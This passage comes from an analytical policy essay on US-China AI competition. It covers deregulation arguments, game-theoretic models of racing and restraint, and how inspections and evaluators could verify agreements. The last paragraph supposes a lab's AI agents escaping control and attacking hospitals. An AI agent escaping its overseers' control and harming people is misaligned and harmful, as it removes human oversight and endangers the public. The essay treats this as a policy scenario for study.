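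The threat works only if China can avoid the harm by agreeing. Goldstein and Salib's bargain differs most from Amodei's plan on this point, because his chip limits are also meant to protect the American lead. The United States would have to be willing to relax its controls, or at least not tighten them, if China slowed down. China would have to believe that a later president would keep the promise.

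A threat could also fail, as pressure did in 2025. China answered wider American restrictions with controls on rare earths, and both governments backed down. If each country can hurt the other, a threat might lead to another trade truce with no agreement on AI.

### The race as a reason not to regulate

The race with China also affects US domestic law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, but people made the same argument again a year later, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

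Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to stay ahead. This belief makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, if regulation slows companies down a lot, and if the lead adds more to national security than the lost safeguards would have. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects all three assumptions.

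Abiri points out that the gap between American and Chinese systems on tests shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The American lead in ability has since held fairly steady, but it is only a few months, which gives little support to the promise that deregulation will bring lasting dominance.

For the second, Abiri draws heavily on other industries, arguing that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD rather than putting carmakers out of business. This is weak evidence about AI, and both companies also benefited from large subsidies. China itself may be a better comparison. Since August 2023 it has required many chatbots to pass a security assessment before their public release, mainly to control political content, and Chinese labs have still kept close to American ones.

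How much a rule reduces a lead also depends on how the rule is designed. A law requiring six weeks of testing before each release would cut a three-month public lead nearly in half, but only once, because a lab could train its next model while it tested the current one. A rule that stopped training during the tests would reduce the lead further with each release.

The third assumption is the hardest to judge in general. A rule that makes labs guard their model weights could both lengthen the American lead and improve safety. Testing whether models can help someone build biological weapons protects Americans even if China doesn't do the same. Other rules, such as detailed reporting on low-risk products, might slow companies down and add little to security. Abiri's argument refutes the claim that any regulation weakens the country, but the benefits and drawbacks of each rule still need to be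 weighed separately.

If both governments accept the Regulation Sacrifice, each can cite the other's lighter rules as a reason to weaken its own. Neither gains on its rival, and both become less safe. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and Abiri's title refers to it.

### Why verification matters

In a stag hunt, a government needs to be confident that its rival will show restraint. That confidence is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a trusting rival is the easiest to exploit. Inspection can help in both cases.

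In the version where a lone racer gets 5, suppose that two times in three the other country discovers the racing early enough to race as well. The country that raced first then gets 5 one time in three and 2 otherwise, or 3 on average. The country that tried to show restraint gets 0 one time in three and 2 otherwise, or about 1.33 on average.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Home country restrains | 4, 4 | 1.33, 3 |
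| Home country races | 3, 1.33 | 2, 2 |

Inspection has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Restraint is now the better choice if the rival is more than 40% likely to show restraint too. The threshold in the original stag hunt was two thirds.

The more people expect a winner to gain, the more reliable inspections have to be. If racing alone is worth 5, the chance of detection must exceed one third to make racing worth less than joint restraint. If racing alone is worth 20, the chance must exceed 89%. Someone who believes that the winner takes all will reject inspections that would satisfy someone who expects short leads. If a small head start is decisive, inspectors also have less time, because they have to find the violation before the head start exists.

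Only some Cold War arms agreements provided for inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. American inspectors stayed at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it.

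AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could find most of them and count their chips. But a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Better algorithms also let a lab do more with the same chips, so any limit based on compute would need regular tightening.

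Amodei regards the outside evaluators in his first step as the key to verification, and compares them to the supervisors that some governments place inside banks. The evaluators could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Unlike banks, however, AI companies have methods to hide from foreign militaries. American officials would probably treat a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic as a spy, and Chinese officials would treat an American one at DeepSeek the same way. Evaluators from a neutral country or an international body might be more acceptable, but Kratsios has rejected any international "scheme of control".

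Evaluators would also have to be careful about what they revealed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is more dangerous when competitors know how close their rivals are, so it would be safer to confirm that a lab had finished its tests without publishing how well its AI system performed.

The Shenzhen promise on military AI is especially hard to verify, because a software update could remove the human from a drone's decisions overnight. Even if a person stays involved, outsiders cannot tell whether that person considers each target or approves hundreds in a minute. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons is also hard to verify, but both countries have strong reasons to keep it, since a machine's mistake could destroy them. By contrast, each army will be tempted to build drones that can choose targets on their own, because such drones have an advantage when the enemy jams radio signals.

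The incident channel needs less inspection, because a country whose agents have escaped its control usually wants others to know that it did not order an attack. But a country that did order one could falsely claim that its agents had escaped. If Beijing warned that a Chinese lab's agents had escaped and were attacking American hospitals, Washington would want the lab's records, or confirmation from an evaluator who worked there, before deciding how to respond. Neither government has said whether it would provide such evidence.
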